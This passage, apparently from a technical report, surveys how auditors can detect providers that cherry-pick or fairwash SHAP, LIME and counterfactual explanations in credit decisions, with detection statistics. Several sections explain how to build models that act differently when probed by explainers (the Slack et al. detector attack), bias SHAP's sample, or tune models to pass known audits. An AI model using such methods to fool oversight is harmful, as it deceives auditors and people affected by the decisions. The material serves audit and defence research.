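A provider can change only the seed and still use the declared model type, method and settings. Recent measurements of how much this affects SHAP vary widely with the data, the model and the part of the ranking compared.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) examines models that predict how goods will be transported. The researchers trained each type of model with 20 seeds and compared the resulting SHAP rankings of 47 features for all 190 pairs of seeds. They scored the overlap between each pair's top five features from 0 (none shared) to 1 (all shared). The average was 0.80 and 0.76 for two decision-tree models but 0.38 for a simple neural network, so two runs of the network typically shared two or three of their top five features. Changing the type of model had an effect of similar size, with an average overlap of 0.44.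 In the most extreme comparison, two types of model shared only one top feature.

The rankings in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) were much steadier. On elite football data, the average rank correlation between seeds, where 1 means the same order, was 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network. So retraining does not always give a provider much to choose from. But a correlation over the whole ranking can misrepresent the stability of the few features that a recipient sees. In the freight study, a linear model had the most stable ranking overall, at 0.917, against 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree-based models, yet the tree-based models had the most stable top fives. Most of the variation in the tree-based rankings came from unimportant features changing places near the bottom.

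*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns SHAP rankings when features are strongly correlated. In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 models on the same data with different seeds and compared their rankings on the same test cases. The order was unstable for 23% of feature pairs. For the least stable pair, it flipped 51% of the time, about the rate expected if the models were evenly split on which feature ranked higher. A provider who wanted either feature in that pair to rank above the other would need only a few training runs. In simulated data, the instability grew with the correlation between features, which fits Sharma and colleagues' account of redundancy.

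All three studies retrained the model for each seed. A bank that has already made its decisions would more likely keep its model and rerun only the explanation method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* covers this case. It kept the model and the applicant fixed, and for each run drew a new sample of 100 records for SHAP to compare the applicant with.

In their opening example, two such runs explain the same refusal from the German Credit dataset, which the model predicted with high confidence. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length as the most important features, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest, so the two lists have no features in common. The researchers found that on the larger of their four datasets, rerunning SHAP generally caused more disagreement than retraining the model, and on the smaller ones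 it generally caused less. They could not fully control another source of chance inside SHAP, so they do not attribute all the variation to the choice of records.

The study used five runs per setting, which is enough to show that explanations vary but too few to reliably find rare ones. An explanation that turns up in 2% of runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in five runs. A provider could run the program far more often. In one of the study's settings, generating 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or just under ten seconds each. At that rate, generating a hundred alternative explanations for one applicant would take about 16 minutes.

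A more stable method is not necessarily more trustworthy. When the researchers replaced the sampled records with a small number of typical ones, SHAP gave more consistent results, but these could differ sharply from the results based on the full training data. A provider could declare this setting, pass every rerun check, and still give applicants different explanations from those the full data would produce.

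### Whether providers do this in practice

These experiments show what a provider could do. Sharma and colleagues write that they present no evidence of X-hacking "in the wild", and Goethals and colleagues describe only hypothetical scenarios.

Krishna et al. (2024), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked data scientists what they do when explanation methods disagree, and found that they often rely on ad hoc rules of thumb. According to Brughmans and colleagues' summary of this research, 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they tended to choose the method they knew best. Someone who always uses a familiar method is not cherry-picking, because the choice does not depend on the result. But the research suggests that many practitioners, even when they are not trying to deceive anyone, have no fixed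 rule that would prevent them from choosing by the result.

Sharma and colleagues' work includes no real case of selection, but that is only weak evidence that selection is rare. A selected explanation can be true of the model and pass a rerun, so the people best placed to expose it are those who saw the discarded runs. Sharma's team suggests comparing a reported explanation with a histogram of explanations from many plausible models, but an unusual explanation could also arise without selection.

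A better reason to doubt that many providers search through runs is that they have an easier way to get the same result. Goethals and colleagues point out that a provider can remove the sensitive features from the list of features DiCE may change. A bank could do this openly and argue that applicants cannot act on advice to change their gender. Searching through runs would mainly appeal to a bank that has promised to leave gender on the list and wants to look as if it kept the promise.

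## What can an auditor find with full access to the declared procedure?

Suppose an auditor checks a bank that has promised to let its counterfactual search change gender, and receives everything the bank has declared: the data, code, model, seeds and ranking rule. Hinns and colleagues call this level of disclosure "best practice". They reserve "ideal" for knowing the models, methods and rule the provider actually used, which only the provider knows.

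With full access, an auditor can take the following steps:

1. Read the code and settings and compare them with the written declaration, looking especially for features that the search may not change.
2. Run past applicants through the declared model and compare the results with the decisions the bank sent out. A mismatch suggests that the bank uses a different model from the one it declared.
3. Rerun the explanation program with the declared seeds and compare the output with the reported explanation.
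4. Generate every explanation that the declared models, methods and seeds allow, score them all with the declared rule, and check that the reported one ranks first.
5. Run the program with new seeds to see how much the explanations vary.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that an auditor can compare code and declaration more systematically by drawing the steps of each as a graph and counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. The auditor can use the same count to measure how far the code departs from common practice in the field. They warn that it is hard to extract the steps correctly from code or text, and that common practice may not be good practice.

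The ranking check in step 4 can expose selection that a simple rerun misses, because a provider who declared several seeds has to report the best explanation among them.

### One provider, two declared rules

Hinns and colleagues try out the ranking check in two examples based on real runs on the Adult data. Bob, again the provider, uses a random forest with a fixed seed and runs DiCE random with ten seeds on each of ten people, which gives ten candidate explanations per person. He secretly wants to avoid explanations that change sex, relationship or marital status, so he reports the best candidate that leaves all three unchanged.

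In Example 4.1, Bob declares a proximity rule based on straight-line distance. The auditor repeats the runs, computes the distances and finds that some of the reported explanations are not the closest available, so Bob has cherry-picked by his own declared rule.

The paper's formula for Bob's secret rule gives a score of +100,000 to any explanation that changes one of the three features. This would reward explanations that, according to the text, Bob wants to avoid, so the formula is apparently missing a minus sign.

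The auditor can also work out what Bob was hiding by listing the candidates better than the one he reported. Bob reports the best candidate that leaves sex, relationship and marital status unchanged, so every better candidate must change at least one of them. A programming mistake would be unlikely to produce this pattern unless nearly all the candidates changed those features anyway.

Example 4.2 changes only the declared rule, which is now sparsity. Bob's secret rule treats an explanation that changes any of the three features as if it changed every feature, which puts it last. The auditor finds no discrepancy for the first ten people, because each reported explanation changes as few features as the best candidate does. Among the first 100 people, the auditor finds 8 who have a candidate that changes fewer features than the one Bob reported.

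Bob can hide his selection better with sparsity than with distance because sparsity produces many more ties. If one candidate changes only sex and another changes only working hours, both count as one change, so Bob can report the second without worsening the sparsity score. Exact ties are much rarer for distances, so when the closest candidate changes a sensitive feature, Bob usually has to report one that is measurably further away to avoid showing that change.

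The auditor in Example 4.2 compares only the number of changes. Elsewhere Hinns and colleagues assume that full access includes the tie-break rule, and using it might have exposed Bob within the first ten people. If he had declared that the lowest seed wins a tie, and seed 3 changed only sex while seed 7 changed only working hours, he would have had to report the result of seed 3. Bob could look afterwards for a tie-break rule that fits all his choices. The obvious one is a preference for features that applicants can act on, but by declaring it he would reveal to the auditor that he avoided the others.

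### How many cases to check

If a share d of all cases contains a discrepancy and the auditor checks n cases at random, the probability of missing every discrepancy is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

At the 8% discrepancy rate in Example 4.2, an auditor who checks ten cases has a 43% chance of finding no discrepancies. The auditor needs to check 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and 56 for a 99% chance.

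| Share of cases with a discrepancy | Chance that ten cases miss it | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 8% | 43% | 36 |
| 3% | 74% | 99 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The 8% figure is only an estimate. Finding 8 discrepancies in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 3.5% to 15%, so the sample needed to catch this Bob could range from 19 to 85 cases.

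A clean result also cannot rule out all selection. If 100 random cases show no discrepancy, the auditor can be 95% confident that the discrepancy rate is below about 3%. For a bank that refuses 50,000 applicants a year, a 3% rate would affect 1,500 people.

These figures assume that the bank cannot predict which cases the auditor will check. Both examples use the first people in the test set, so a provider who expected this could report honestly for those people and select explanations for everyone else. The auditor can reduce this risk by drawing the sample at random after the bank has issued its explanations.

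Computing time should rarely force an auditor to use a small sample. Checking 100 people with ten seeds each takes 1,000 runs, which would take less than three hours even at ten seconds per run, roughly the speed of one of the SHAP set-ups described earlier. Small samples are a more serious problem when the auditor sees only the explanations a few applicants have brought in.

Checking many applicants also makes it harder for the bank to hunt for a convenient seed, provided it has to use the same seed for everyone. Suppose half of all runs avoid the sensitive features for any one applicant. If the bank may choose a separate seed for each applicant, it needs two tries per applicant on average. If one seed has to work for ten applicants and their results are independent, it needs about 1,000 tries on average, and for 100 applicants the search is hopeless. In practice, the results may not be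 independent. A program that restarts from the same seed for each applicant makes many of the same random choices each time, so a seed that avoids gender for one applicant may be more likely to avoid it for the next.

### Comparing the report with fresh runs

The ranking check covers only the seeds the provider declared. The auditor has to try other seeds to find out whether the provider chose the declared ones because of the results they gave.

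Suppose a bank declares that it runs SHAP once per applicant with a random seed. The auditor reruns the program for one applicant with 99 new seeds, then ranks the bank's explanation and the 99 new ones by how well they suit the bank, for instance by how little weight they give to gender. If the bank's explanation came from a single honest run, it is equally likely to have any rank. An honest bank therefore has a 1% chance of reporting an explanation more favourable than all 99 new ones, or slightly less if ties are possible.

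More generally, if m out of n fresh runs are at least as favourable as the reported one, the chance that a single honest run would look this favourable is at most about

(m + 1) / (n + 1).

The auditor has to decide what counts as favourable before looking at the results. Otherwise the auditor could search for a measure that makes the bank look guilty, just as a bank can search for a rule that makes it look innocent.

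About ten of every 1,000 honest explanations will beat all their fresh runs in this test. A result of 1% refers to that rate, not to the chance that the bank is honest.

The test also misses a lot of selection when the auditor applies it to one applicant. Suppose the bank ran the program 20 times and reported the most favourable result, and the auditor ran it another 99 times. The most favourable of all 119 runs is the bank's with probability 20/119, or 17%, so the auditor would miss the selection about five times out of six. If the auditor instead flags any explanation among the top five of 100, the chance of catching the bank rises to 61%, but the test also flags 5% of honestly reported explanations.

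The test is even weaker for counterfactuals if the auditor checks only whether an explanation mentions gender. If 30 of the 99 fresh runs also leave gender out, an honest run would look this favourable about 31% of the time, so the omission gives little reason for suspicion.

The evidence becomes much stronger when the auditor combines applicants. Suppose 20 applicants all received explanations that left out gender, although only half of the fresh runs for each applicant did so. If the bank's runs were honest and independent, the chance of this would be about one in a million. If 90% of fresh runs leave out gender, the chance rises to 12%, and the auditor would need about 50 applicants to reduce it to 0.5%. If the bank uses one seed for everybody, the runs are not independent, but the auditor can rerun the whole group with each new seed and compare the number of explanations without gender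 in the bank's run with the number in each fresh run.

The fresh runs have to follow the whole declared procedure. If a bank declares that it runs seeds 1 to 10 and reports the best result, the auditor should draw new sets of ten seeds and take the best result from each. Comparing the bank's reported result with these shows whether seeds 1 to 10 were unusually lucky for the bank. Comparing it with single runs would make an honest bank look selective.

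### Varying the model as well as the seed

Sharma and colleagues suggest explanation histograms, which extend the comparison to other models. An auditor with the raw data uses automatic model-building software to produce many plausible models, as Sharma and colleagues did in their experiments. The auditor computes the same explanation for each model, plots the results as a histogram and marks the reported value on it. A reported value in the extreme tails or outside the histogram would be consistent with X-hacking. In Sharma and colleagues' example, the histogram shows the slope between height and its SHAP values across the heart disease models.

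A value's position in such a histogram is harder to interpret than its position among fresh runs. Fresh runs come from a procedure that the bank declared, so it is clear what an honest result would look like. The models in a histogram come from a search that the auditor designed, and a search with more neural networks and fewer decision trees could put the same reported value at a different percentile. Sharma and colleagues accept that the models an auditor tries may not be representative, and they recommend using knowledge of the field to guide the search. They see the main purpose as finding out how sensitive the explanation is to the choice of model.

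The histogram is also least likely to reveal X-hacking when X-hacking is easiest. If many accurate models share the explanation an analyst wants, the analyst can find one quickly, and the reported value will lie well inside the histogram.

The results describe what could have happened, whether the auditor varies only the seed or the model too. Suppose a bank trained 50 models before declaring its procedure and kept one that relies on relationship and barely uses sex. If the auditor varies only the seed, every fresh run uses that model, so an explanation that leaves out sex will be typical. Varying the model too might produce a histogram in which most other models give sex a larger share. The auditor would then know that the choice of model mattered, but the histogram would be the same for a bank that trained only one model and happened to get this one. Fresh runs can therefore show what is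 typical of the declared procedure, but not which models, methods or rules the bank discarded before declaring it.

### Why an honest rerun can fail

An honest provider can also fail the most basic check, because the same code and seed do not always give the same output on another machine.

One reason is rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Programs that split a calculation among several processors may add numbers in a different order on each run. The differences are usually harmless, but they can matter at a cutoff. If the model accepts scores of 0.5 or more, an altered record that scores almost exactly 0.5 may enter DiCE's pool of possible explanations on one machine but not on another. The program then draws at random from a different pool, so the same seed can produce an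 entirely different explanation.

Time limits cause a similar problem. A search that stops after 60 seconds will try more candidates on a fast computer than on a slow one. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend stating limits as a number of iterations or model evaluations. If a time limit is unavoidable, they want the provider to report the hardware too. They also ask software developers to give users control over every seed and to remove hidden sources of randomness as far as possible.

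An auditor can narrow down the cause of a failed rerun by repeating it on one machine. If the results differ between runs, the program contains some randomness that the declared seed does not control. If the results match each other but not the report, the bank must have used different hardware, a different software version or a procedure other than the one it declared, and the auditor can ask the bank to repeat the run on its own system.

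The direction of the mismatches also helps show whether rounding caused them. Rounding errors should make the reported explanations more favourable to the bank about half the time. If all 15 mismatches favour the bank, rounding is an unlikely cause, since the chance of that is about 1 in 33,000.

Auditors can allow for small numerical differences by accepting results within a margin, but that margin can hide selection. In the earlier example of a ranking rule chosen after the results, the explanation that changes gender is only about 0.019 further from the applicant than its rival. An auditor who treats distances within 0.02 of each other as equal would accept either explanation.

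### Models built to mislead the explanation method

A bank can follow its declared procedure exactly and still mislead the auditor if it has designed the model so that the explanation method gives false results. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build such a model.

Slack and colleagues exploited the way LIME and SHAP probe a model with altered copies of a record. Many of these copies look unlike any real person because they combine values that rarely occur together, so Slack and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish real records from altered ones. Their combined model applies a biased rule to records the detector classifies as real and a harmless rule to those it classifies as altered. Applicants therefore receive biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly receive outputs from the harmless rule.

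They tested this on data about criminal defendants (COMPAS), violent crime in US communities, and German loan applicants. The biased rules used only race, or only gender for the loans. The table shows how often the attack made a harmless feature rank as most important instead of the sensitive one, when the harmless rule used a single feature.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME misled | SHAP misled |
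|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The models built to mislead LIME still made the biased decision in every real test case. Those built to mislead SHAP did so in only 75% to 91% of cases, because their detectors sometimes classified real records as altered. A provider that wants to mislead SHAP may therefore have to accept a less biased model than it wanted.

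Rerunning LIME or SHAP on such a model reproduces the misleading explanation, and changing the random seed usually produces a similar one. Proof that the bank ran the declared program correctly would not reveal the problem either, because the bank did run it correctly.

Full access gives the auditor other ways to discover the problem. Slack and colleagues assume that regulators can only send inputs to the model and observe the outputs. An auditor with the code could notice that the model contains a detector and two separate rules, although this would be harder if the provider had trained a single neural network to imitate them. The auditor can also ignore the explanations and count the real decisions. The biased rule for COMPAS labels every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, so a table of decisions by race would reveal it. Subtler bias would be harder to detect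 this way.

Some later defences work without the code. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) compare the model's decision on each altered record with its decisions on the most similar real records. If the model treats altered records very differently from their real neighbours, it may be switching between rules. With the right alarm threshold, their test identified every deceptive model on the same three datasets and raised no false alarms. Any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked for SHAP, but LIME needed one between 0.11 and 0.12. They could find this narrow range because they already knew which models were deceptive, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know that.

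They also developed a fix that discards suspicious altered records and generates new ones until enough remain. With this change, race reappeared among the important features for COMPAS. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the same general remedy, keeping altered records close to real data.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original COMPAS results almost exactly. They also tried another defence, which multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combination withstood detectors of higher accuracy than either method did alone. But they tested it only against detectors built to deceive LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a fair test would need a detector built to deceive the combination.

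A provider can also distort SHAP's results without changing the model. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) manipulated the sample of records that SHAP compares a case against. This reduced the apparent importance of a sensitive feature in a simulated fairness audit, and the manipulation went undetected. An auditor who reruns SHAP with the provider's sample will get the same result as the provider, but one who has the full data can draw new random samples and apply the fresh-run test.

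Counterfactual methods have a similar weakness. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes models that appear to offer protected and non-protected groups equally easy routes to a better decision. The provider trains the model together with a small, secret change to the input. When the provider applies this change to members of the non-protected group, the declared search finds them a much easier route. In one example, the change alters a male applicant's age by only half a year. An auditor who runs the search on the original records will see equal treatment. Testing small random changes to the records might reveal the difference, but could easily miss the combination the provider built into the model.

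## What can be checked when the model, the seeds or the ranking rule is missing?

Auditors will often get less than the full procedure. A bank might treat its model as a trade secret, and its staff might not have recorded every seed. Hinns and colleagues list four cases of such partial access. In each one, the auditor has to estimate the missing part and can compare the reported explanation only with a range of possible results.

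### What each gap takes away

If the bank keeps its model private, the auditor may still be able to send inputs to the model and see its decisions. With that access, the auditor can confirm that a reported counterfactual reverses the decision, and can rerun DiCE random with the declared seed, because this method uses only the model's outputs. But the auditor cannot read the model, so a hidden rule like the one Slack and colleagues built is harder to find.

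If the bank allows no queries either, the auditor has to train a substitute model on the bank's past decisions. The auditor then cannot rerun the procedure exactly or check the ranking exactly. A substitute that matches the bank's decisions for 95% of applicants may still misclassify many counterfactuals, because these tend to lie close to the line between acceptance and refusal, where similar models are most likely to give different results.

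A bank may also share its training code but not the seed it trained the model with. Hinns and colleagues say the auditor then has to treat every possible model seed as allowed. A counterfactual that fails on the auditor's retrained model may still be correct for the bank's model, so a mismatch no longer proves anything. They do not discuss it, but if the auditor also has the training data and the seed is a small number, the auditor can try one seed after another until a retrained model reproduces every past decision. At one minute per model, 10,000 seeds would take about a week.

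When only the explanation seed is missing, the auditor has the right model but cannot repeat the reported run. Trying new seeds until the same explanation turns up is a poor substitute, because an explanation that contains a randomly drawn income may never recur exactly, even if the reported run was honest. The auditor also cannot check the ranking without knowing which candidates the bank chose from. The fresh-run test still works because it only requires new seeds.

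Finally, the bank may not have fixed its ranking rule. The rule can also involve chance, for instance when it scores plausibility with a small neural network that someone has to train first. The auditor can still identify explanations that few rules would rank first. But in the earlier example with five candidates, the bank could easily justify either e1, which changes gender, or e3, which does not, so the auditor cannot check the choice that matters most to the applicant.

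### Two hundred runs with different seeds

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could recognise selection from the quality of the explanations alone. They trained random forests on the Adult data and used DiCE random to generate one counterfactual for each of the same 500 people. They tried 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the explanation search. With each seed they ran the search twice, once with all features editable and once with the sensitive features fixed, for a total of 200 runs. The restricted runs represented a provider who avoids sensitive explanations.

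Pairing the runs by seed gave 100 comparisons of the average number of features changed. In 25 of these, the restricted run changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one. Judged by sparsity, a provider who hides sensitive features would therefore look better than an open provider about a quarter of the time.

A search with fewer options can do better if, like DiCE random, it checks only some of them. Suppose only two of twelve features can reverse a decision on their own, and the bank bars three of the others. A search that picks one feature at random now finds a useful one 22% of the time instead of 17%, and is less likely to add needless changes. A search that checked every option would not benefit, because the best explanation in a larger set is at least as good as the best in any part of it. Hinns and colleagues likewise note that, with a fixed computing budget, a smaller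 space is easier to search well, but the search can no longer find some explanations an auditor would want to see.

Proximity and plausibility showed similar variation. Changing the explanation seed affected sparsity more than changing the model seed did. Switching between the DiCE library's search methods changed the results more than rerunning DiCE random did, so an auditor who does not know the method faces a wider range of plausible results than one who lacks only the seed. A provider could also exploit this range using deterministic methods.

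Hinns and colleagues conclude that cherry-picked explanations are statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones on these measures, which is nearly right for a single report, but the restriction did have an effect. The restricted runs changed fewer features in 25 of the 100 pairs, whereas we would expect about 50 if the restriction made no difference. As a rough estimate, if the averages follow a bell curve and the paired runs are otherwise unrelated, the restriction shifted the average by about one standard deviation. A test that wrongly flags 5% of unrestricted runs would then catch about 24% of restricted ones, which is better than guessing but far too weak to support an accusation.

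The experiment also simulates cherry-picking by restricting the search. A provider who instead searched freely and then discarded explanations might affect the scores differently.

### Counting the features that explanations change

Quality scores are an indirect way to look for this kind of selection. If a provider hides every explanation that changes sex, relationship or marital status, those features will never appear in its reports, and an auditor can check this by counting. The experiment did not measure how often they appeared, so the argument that follows is an inference from its design, not a finding of Hinns and colleagues.

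If sensitive features appear in 20% of fresh runs, the probability that none of 50 independent reported cases mentions them is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. Twenty-one cases are enough to bring the probability below 1%. If the features appear in only 5% of fresh runs, the auditor needs 90 cases to get below 1%. With the 500 people in the experiment, the probability of complete absence is about 0.7% even if the features appear in just 1% of fresh runs. So the auditor may be able to detect the restriction in the same data in which the quality scores barely showed it.

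For this test, the auditor needs only a model and method close enough to the bank's to estimate s, not the bank's explanation seed. If the rate differs between applicants, using the average for everyone is cautious, because it overstates the chance of an innocent result. If every fresh run for one applicant changes sex and the bank's explanation does not, that case alone is strong evidence.

A missing model seed is a bigger problem, because all the bank's explanations come from the same model. Suppose one in 20 retrained models never produces an explanation that changes a sensitive feature. Then the bank had a 5% chance of training such a model by luck, and checking more applicants will not reduce that chance. The auditor would have to find out which model the bank used, for instance by comparing the bank's decisions with those of the retrained models.

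A provider hiding sensitive explanations could also report some of them to make detection harder. If 20% of explanations are sensitive, an honest provider would report about ten in 50 cases, but would report five or fewer about 5% of the time. It would therefore be hard to prove from 50 cases that a provider had hidden half of them. With 500 cases, an honest provider would be expected to report 100, and the chance of it reporting 50 or fewer is less than one in a million.

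Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) already count features in this way in *PreCoF*, but to find discrimination by the model rather than selection by the provider. They compare how often each feature appears in the counterfactuals of a protected group and of everyone else. In the Adult data, marital status was the feature most over-represented in women's explanations compared with men's. Their method tries default values for each feature in turn, so an auditor with query access could generate the explanations without relying on the bank's.

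The same count can reveal bias even when the model does not use sex directly. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes the method as removing the sensitive feature before training, then looking for other features that affect the groups differently. Marital status might therefore reveal the bias of a provider that hides only sex. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) makes a related comparison for credit decisions by matching applicants of similar merit from different groups and checking whether their explanations are consistent.

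The provider can answer the frequency test by openly declaring the sensitive features off limits. This constraint is common and often sensible. According to *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, when people want advice on getting a better decision, the search often covers only the few features they can influence. Once a bank has declared such a rule, the auditor should expect sex to be absent from its explanations, and the 1 in 70,000 figure is no longer evidence against the bank.

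The auditor can still run the search without the restriction and report how often sex would have appeared, but the result would not be evidence that the bank broke its rule. The frequency test is therefore useful mainly against a provider who claims that every feature is editable, or who will not say which features are.

### Why a better explanation is easy to show and hard to rule out

Counting features gives the auditor a probability, but the definition of cherry-picking depends on whether any admissible explanation ranks above the reported one. Hinns and colleagues compare trying to settle this through repeated runs to the halting problem in computer science, where no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. In their comparison, the auditor can never be sure that the next run of a randomised search will not produce something new.

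The comparison is helpful in one respect. Seeing a program stop proves that it stops, but watching it run for a year does not prove that it will run forever. Similarly, finding one better explanation proves that the reported one is not top-ranked, but a thousand runs without finding one do not prove that it is. A better explanation also shows only that the bank could have found it, not that the bank had seen it.

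Comparing the auditor's task to the halting problem makes it sound more hopeless than it is. No amount of computing time solves the halting problem, because it concerns all possible programs, whereas the auditor has one program and each run of it ends. Hinns and colleagues acknowledge that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the set of distinct explanations for one applicant is typically finite. The obstacle is computing time. NumPy, a Python library commonly used to generate random numbers, traditionally accepts about 4.3 billion different seeds. At ten seconds per run, trying them all for one applicant would take about 1,360 years on a single processor. At a tenth of a second per run, 1,000 processors could do it in five days.

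In the worst case, they point out, the auditor has to score every explanation in the space. Some ranking rules allow a much shorter check. Suppose an application has 12 features with 40 possible values each, so there are about 17 billion billion possible records. The bank declares sparsity as its ranking rule and reports an explanation that changes two features. Only single-feature changes could have higher utility, and there are 12 × 39 = 468 of them. The auditor can run them all through the model without knowing any seed. If none reverses the decision, no sparser explanation exists, whichever method the bank used. If the bank had reported three changes, the auditor would also have to check 100,386 two-feature changes, which a computer can still do.

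In Alice's case, one query would have been enough: the same application with gender changed to male.

This shortcut does not settle ties, and it depends on the ranking rule. Under a distance rule, several small changes together can be closer than one large change, so there are usually many more possible rivals.

### Simplified models that look fairer than the original

A provider with a private model can also give a misleading account of the model as a whole, usually through a surrogate. This is a small, readable model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the decisions of a complicated one. *Fairwashing* (2019) coined the term for using a surrogate to make an unfair model look fair, and presented LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for simple lists of rules that agree closely with the original model while treating groups more equally. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*,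 Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such surrogates also worked for decisions they had not been built to explain, and for other models. They expected fairwashing to be difficult to detect in practice.

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposes FRAUD-Detect, which it describes as the first method for detecting fairwashing. In its scenario, people who suspect discrimination give an auditor their data and the decisions they received. The company has to supply a surrogate model that the auditor can query, but the auditor does not need access to the original model.

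FRAUD-Detect measures the surrogate's mistakes in each group separately. To see why, suppose a bank approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the auditor has data on equal numbers of both.

| | Real decisions | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| Women approved | 40% | 42% | 50% |
| Share of approved men it also approves | | 90% | 80% |
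| Share of refused men it approves | | 10% | 5% |
| Share of approved women it also approves | | 90% | 95% |
| Share of refused women it approves | | 10% | 20% |
| Agreement with the real decisions | | 90% | 86% |

The fairwashed surrogate hides the whole gap between men and women, but its overall agreement is only four percentage points lower, so an auditor who checked only agreement could easily miss the deception. The deception shows in the group figures, because the surrogate predicts too few favourable outcomes for men and too many for women. FRAUD-Detect combines these differences into one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It reports fairwashing when the divergence exceeds a threshold.

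The honest surrogate also understates the gap, at 16 points instead of 20, so a surrogate that looks somewhat fairer than the original does not prove deceit. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this understatement occurs whenever the original model is unfair and an imperfect surrogate makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups. The shortfall is the real gap multiplied by (1 + F − T), where T is the share of people approved by the original model whom the surrogate also approves, and F is the share of people refused by the original model whom the surrogate approves. Here it is 20 × (1 + 0.1 − 0.9) = 4 points.

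The evaluation of the method covered three datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. In one COMPAS test, halving the gap shown by a decision tree quadrupled the divergence. The evaluation also covered a company that knows about the detector and tries to stay below its threshold. For one model with a real gap of 21.4 points, a threshold of 0.2 let through a surrogate with no gap. With a stricter threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap the company could show was 10.7 points, half the real one.

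The method would not help much against Bob. It works because a misleading surrogate gets some decisions wrong, whereas all of Bob's counterfactuals are correct.

### Checking one source against another

FRAUD-Detect relies on the decisions people actually received. If an auditor instead gets everything through an interface run by the company, the company can connect that interface to a fairer model than the one its customers face. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, since revised to build on work from 2025) that an auditor who uses only this interface cannot detect the switch if the fairer model passes the fairness test.

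They propose comparing the interface with a second source that the company cannot tailor to the auditor, such as its public website. They note that researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections. Such discrepancies need not be deliberate, but nobody could have noticed them from the official interface alone.

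The two sources do not have to match perfectly. In a simulation with the Adult data, the audit interface includes each person's gender, while the second source has only a first name, from which a simple rule guesses gender with 94.2% accuracy. The simulated company gives women favourable decisions at only 24% of the rate for men and hides this by turning some of the women's refusals into approvals on the audit interface. When it changed 32% of those refusals, cross-checking 127 of 750 queries detected the manipulation 70% of the time, and cross-checking about 340 detected it every time. The 70% is puzzling because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' formula for the detection rate gives nearly 100% with these numbers.

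They also show that the auditor must not rely on the company's figure for the guessing rule's accuracy. A dishonest company would understate that accuracy so that its manipulation looked like ordinary error.

An auditor checking a bank could use the letters that applicants received as the second source. These can be matched exactly to the interface's answers, so one mismatch would show that something was wrong, unless the bank had updated its model in the meantime. But the comparison would not catch a bank that selects among true explanations, because the bank can use the same model and make the same selection in both places.

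### How much can queries establish?

Whether auditors should accept query access at all is disputed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access to a model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and internal test results. The paper mainly concerns the most advanced AI systems, whose external audits had until then relied mostly on queries.

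They object that auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the results depend on the auditors' choice. A developer who knows the test can adjust the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. They also consider explanations based only on queries unreliable, because these often fail to identify which inputs caused a decision. Hansen (2023), in *Model-agnostic auditing a lost cause?*, has similar doubts about plots that show how a model's output changes with one feature, especially where the parties' interests conflict.

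In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

Their most general objection is that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. This is true, but some questions need only modest assumptions. The 468 queries in the earlier example guarantee that no sparser explanation exists if the listed values are the only possible ones and the bank gives the auditor the real model. Queries are much less reliable for finding a rare hidden rule, because the auditor may never enter an input that triggers it.

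Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusing auditors access than they may seem. Casper and colleagues describe ways for auditors to study a model without taking a copy. Auditors could work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or run tests through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers. They could also develop tests on a mock version and have the company run them on the real one. Confidentiality agreements, which are standard in financial auditing, would cover what the auditors learn.

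White-box access would still not show whether a bank had tried other seeds, because a finished model has no record of the explanations the bank discarded. Internal test results and documentation, which count as outside-the-box access, are the records most likely to show them, but only if the bank's staff wrote down the discarded runs and the bank hands over everything they wrote.

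## What can be learned from the explanations alone?

Refused applicants rarely get to see a bank's model, code or records, but they can compare the explanations they received. Suppose 200 of them pool their applications and the counterfactual explanations the bank sent them. They then have explanation-only access, the lowest of the three levels of access that Hinns and colleagues distinguish.

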